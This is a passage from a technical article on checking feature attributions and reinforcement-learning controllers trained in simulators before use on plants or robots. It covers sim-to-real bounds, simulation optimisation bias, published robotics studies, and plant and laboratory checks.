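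Even the action attributions hold only for a given state and a fixed baseline. If random disturbances with a variance of 1 occur at every step, the sums in the table are also the long-run variances of the deviations. The first deviation then has a standard deviation of 1.15 in the simulator and 1.67 in the plant. Averaged over operation, the contribution of $x_1$ to the action is 44% larger in the plant than in the simulator.

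### What a bound on performance guarantees

Researchers have derived limits on how far a controller's performance can differ between a simulator and reality. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any controller

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$J$ and $\hat J$ are the average returns in reality and in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the simulated reward, and $\epsilon_P$ is the largest error in the probability the simulator assigns to any event at the next step. A second version of the theorem adds a term for differences between simulated and real sensor readings.

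The bound is often too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1, no reward error and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, it allows a gap of 99, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound is even looser for a deterministic simulator. If the simulator predicts 50.00 degrees and the tank reaches 50.01, it has assigned probability 1 to an outcome that did not occur, so $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 1.

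Even a tighter bound on performance would not bound the attribution error. Action attributions do not depend on the return. Sensitivities are slopes of the return, and a small error in the return allows a large error in its slope. Outcome attributions are differences between returns, and these differences can be much smaller than the returns. In the example above, the gap between the two simulated outcome attributions equals the gap between two returns, $-3.92$ with only the first reading and $-4.04$ with only the second. Errors of about 0.06 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the order of the attributions, although an error of that size, about 1.5% of each return, would be excellent if only the controller's total performance mattered.

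### Controllers that exploit the simulator's mistakes

Training favours the behaviour that earns the most reward in the simulator, even if it does so only because of a simulator error. Suppose two controllers would both score 10 in the plant, and each one's simulated score is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one score is too high three times out of four, so the higher of the two averages 10.5. With ten candidates, the highest score averages almost 11, and a training algorithm tries far more than ten.

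Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. For controllers with parameters $\theta$ and a simulator with uncertain physical constants $\xi$, they define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big] \ge 0,$$

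where $\hat J_n$ is the average score over $n$ sampled simulators. The bias is never negative, even if the errors in the constants average out to zero. In robotics, the review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a controller can perform very well in simulation merely by abusing such inaccuracies.

A simulator can contain many exploitable errors, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts into errors of observation, action, transition and reward. For the heated tank, these could be a thermometer with no noise, a heater that responds without delay, perfect mixing, and a reward that ignores wear on the switchgear.

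A controller trained on the simulated heater without delay may learn to react sharply to the latest temperature reading, because this works in the simulator. SHAP then ranks that reading first, which accurately describes the controller. An outcome attribution computed in the simulator confirms that the reading is valuable. In the plant, the heater responds late, so the sharp reactions make the temperature swing. No test inside the same simulator will reveal this problem.

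*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) documents this kind of failure in a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. The study doesn't cover infrastructure or attribution methods, but its simulator was validated on recordings, much as a plant's would be. Singh rebuilt the network, trained new versions on the 200 seconds of simulated walking that its developers had released, and trained controllers inside those versions. The final test used a separate physics model of the robot, not hardware.

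The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings they had not seen but, in Singh's words, "useless for policy training". Controllers trained in three of them fell in every test episode. A controller trained in the developers' released simulator fell in 10% of episodes, although its return during training was lower (2.07, against 3.79 to 5.13 for the other three). The recordings help explain the failures because they contain no falls, so the rebuilt simulators produced a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. The failed controllers also moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the states the developers' own controller reached.

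Plant records that cover years of normal operation and hardly any trips also contain little data on abnormal states. Outcome attributions are particularly vulnerable to this gap because hiding a reading makes the controller act badly, which takes the simulator into states that good operation avoids.

More accurate simulators did not reliably produce better controllers. Singh trained 18 copies of the released simulator a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed, and Singh does not know why. The evidence is limited because all the copies came from one simulator, the controllers were trained only briefly, and most of the study's planned comparisons between accuracy checks were inconclusive.

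A simulator's error also depends on how far ahead it predicts. Simulators trained to predict one step from recorded states had 10% less error at one step than those trained to predict from their own earlier predictions, but twice as much error at 100 steps. An engineer who wants ten-step or steady-state sensitivities should therefore validate the simulator over the same horizon.

### Attribution maps in simulation and on a real robot car

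Direct comparisons of attributions in simulation and reality are rare. One from October 2026, also from robotics, uses a small camera-guided car on a model road. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three controllers entirely in simulation. The first was a standard controller, the second trained on images with randomly varied appearance, and the third trained on images whose appearance varied most in the areas that DeepLIFT marked as unimportant for steering.

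On one road layout, the standard controller drove 96% as far as the third controller in simulation, but only 13% as far on the physical version. On real images, the standard controller's DeepLIFT attributions moved partly off the lane, and the second controller's were scattered over the background. The third controller's stayed on the lane markings and road edges in both simulated and real images.

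The network is the same in simulation and on the road, so its attributions changed because its inputs changed. An action attribution that an engineer has verified on simulated readings may therefore not describe what the controller does with real ones. The study is weaker evidence that good maps explain good driving, because the researchers judged the maps by eye and computed no similarity score. They had also trained the third controller to keep its attributions close to those of the second controller on clean images, so some of its stability came from that training. They acknowledge that a plausible map does not guarantee successful control.

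### Repeating the test with other simulator settings

A simple precaution is to repeat the whole attribution test with different plausible values for the simulator's uncertain constants. Muratore and colleagues similarly vary masses, friction and other constants while training controllers, and use an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop training. Their controllers for a ball-balancing plate and a pole on a cart worked on the real devices without further training.

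In the two-deviation example, the uncertain constant is the strength of the first actuator. If the real strength is $b$ times the simulated strength, the first deviation shrinks by a factor of $0.9 - 0.4b$. The two deviations are equally costly at $b = 0.5$, and below that the first is more costly. An engineer who tries values of $b$ from 0.2 to 1.2 will see the ranking change and will know to measure the actuator's strength before relying on the ranking.

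A tester who tries only values from 0.8 to 1.2 will see the same ranking every time and may call it robust, although the true value is 0.25. Repeating the test shows how much a result depends on the constants the tester chose to vary, within the range they thought plausible. It cannot detect a missing mechanism, because if the program contains no heater delay, for example, no choice of settings will produce one.

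The simulations need not take long. For the furnace, simulating 500 taps at each of 20 settings would take no longer than simulating the original dataset. But each network is then trained on a twentieth of the data, which also affects its attributions, so the engineer should compare the results with those of a network trained on 500 taps at the original settings.

### Checks on the plant

Small step tests measure the process itself, so they can expose an error in the known answer whatever its cause, including a mechanism that nobody modelled. Choosing the step size involves the same trade-off as for finite differences in a simulator, except that sensor noise limits how small the step can be. The variance from noise grows as $1/h^2$ when the step $h$ shrinks (*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, 2026).

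Suppose the tank's thermometer has a random error of 0.1 degrees. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.14 degrees. With a heating step of 1 kilowatt, the engineer measures the ten-step sensitivity as $0.13 \pm 0.14$, which is useless because the error is as large as the estimate. A step of 10 kilowatts gives $0.13 \pm 0.014$ but moves the temperature by 1.3 degrees. If the process cannot tolerate that, the engineer must repeat the smaller step 100 times to get the same precision.

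Large errors are much easier to find. If an operator pushes the first deviation in the controller example to 1 and lets the controller respond, the simulator predicts a next reading of 0.5, but the actual reading will be about 0.8. With a sensor error of 0.1, a single test is enough to raise suspicion about the simulator.

Step tests are still too risky near a trip. They also measure the closed-loop effect unless someone switches the controller off, so if it stays on, the engineer has to compare the results with the simulator's closed-loop answer.

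A new controller can also receive live readings and compute its actions while the installed controller continues to operate the plant. Engineers can then check whether the readings fall outside the range of the simulated ones, and whether the action attributions change as they did for the robot car. They can also compute the model ground truth on real readings by changing one input at a time in the software. But they cannot see how the plant would react to the new actions, so they cannot check outcome attributions, and a controller that exploits a missing delay will look normal throughout the trial. The states also result from the installed controller's actions, so they are not the right background for the new one.

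Conversely, engineers can run the installed controller in the simulator and compare the result with plant records. Suppose the old controller's gain on the first actuator is 0.2. In the simulator the deviation shrinks by a factor of $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, but in the records it shrinks by a factor of $0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85$. The difference exposes the weak actuator without any experiment. Of the checks Singh tried on the 18 copies and their original, running the developers' controller inside each simulator best predicted whether newly trained controllers would walk, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Singh cautions that this may only measure how much a copy differs from the simulator in which that controller was trained. The check needs a trusted controller, which most working plants have but a new robotics project may lack. It cannot reveal errors in states that the trusted controller never visits.

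### Laboratory devices with known causes

Attribution methods can also be tested on something between a simulator and a plant, a real physical system simple enough for its causes to be known. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two that they built, a small wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers, and a light tunnel with a lamp and two rotating polarisers. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41, so the researchers could check their list of cause-and-effect relations with randomised experiments.

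Their trials show how misleading synthetic tests can be. They used an algorithm to find the law relating the light passing through the polarisers to the angle between them. It found the correct formula in every run on simulated data with added noise, but on real measurements it gave a different formula for each random start, although all of them fitted about equally well. Another algorithm, designed to find causes in time series, did no better than guessing on the wind tunnel data, even though they were of the type it was meant for.

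Gamella and colleagues did not test attribution methods, but the devices would suit such a test. The light through two polarisers at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ follows

$$I = I_0\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2), \qquad \frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta_1} = -I_0\sin 2(\theta_1 - \theta_2),$$

so the true sensitivity is available for real sensor data. The wind tunnel could supply a real suppressor variable. The weather changes all the barometer readings together, and a model that estimates fan power from the pressure inside the tunnel can use the barometer for outside air to cancel that change. One configuration even has a controller that adjusts the fans to hold the pressure constant, which would allow a comparison of open-loop and closed-loop answers.

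A relation missing from the list of known answers may be an effect too weak for the experiments to detect, so an attribution to that input is not necessarily wrong. The tunnels also have no chemistry and none of a furnace's long delays. Gamella and colleagues warn that success on such simple systems may not transfer to larger ones, and recommend the chambers as a sanity check. A method that fails in the chambers, where the sensors are real and the law comes from a physics textbook, is unlikely to do better on a furnace.
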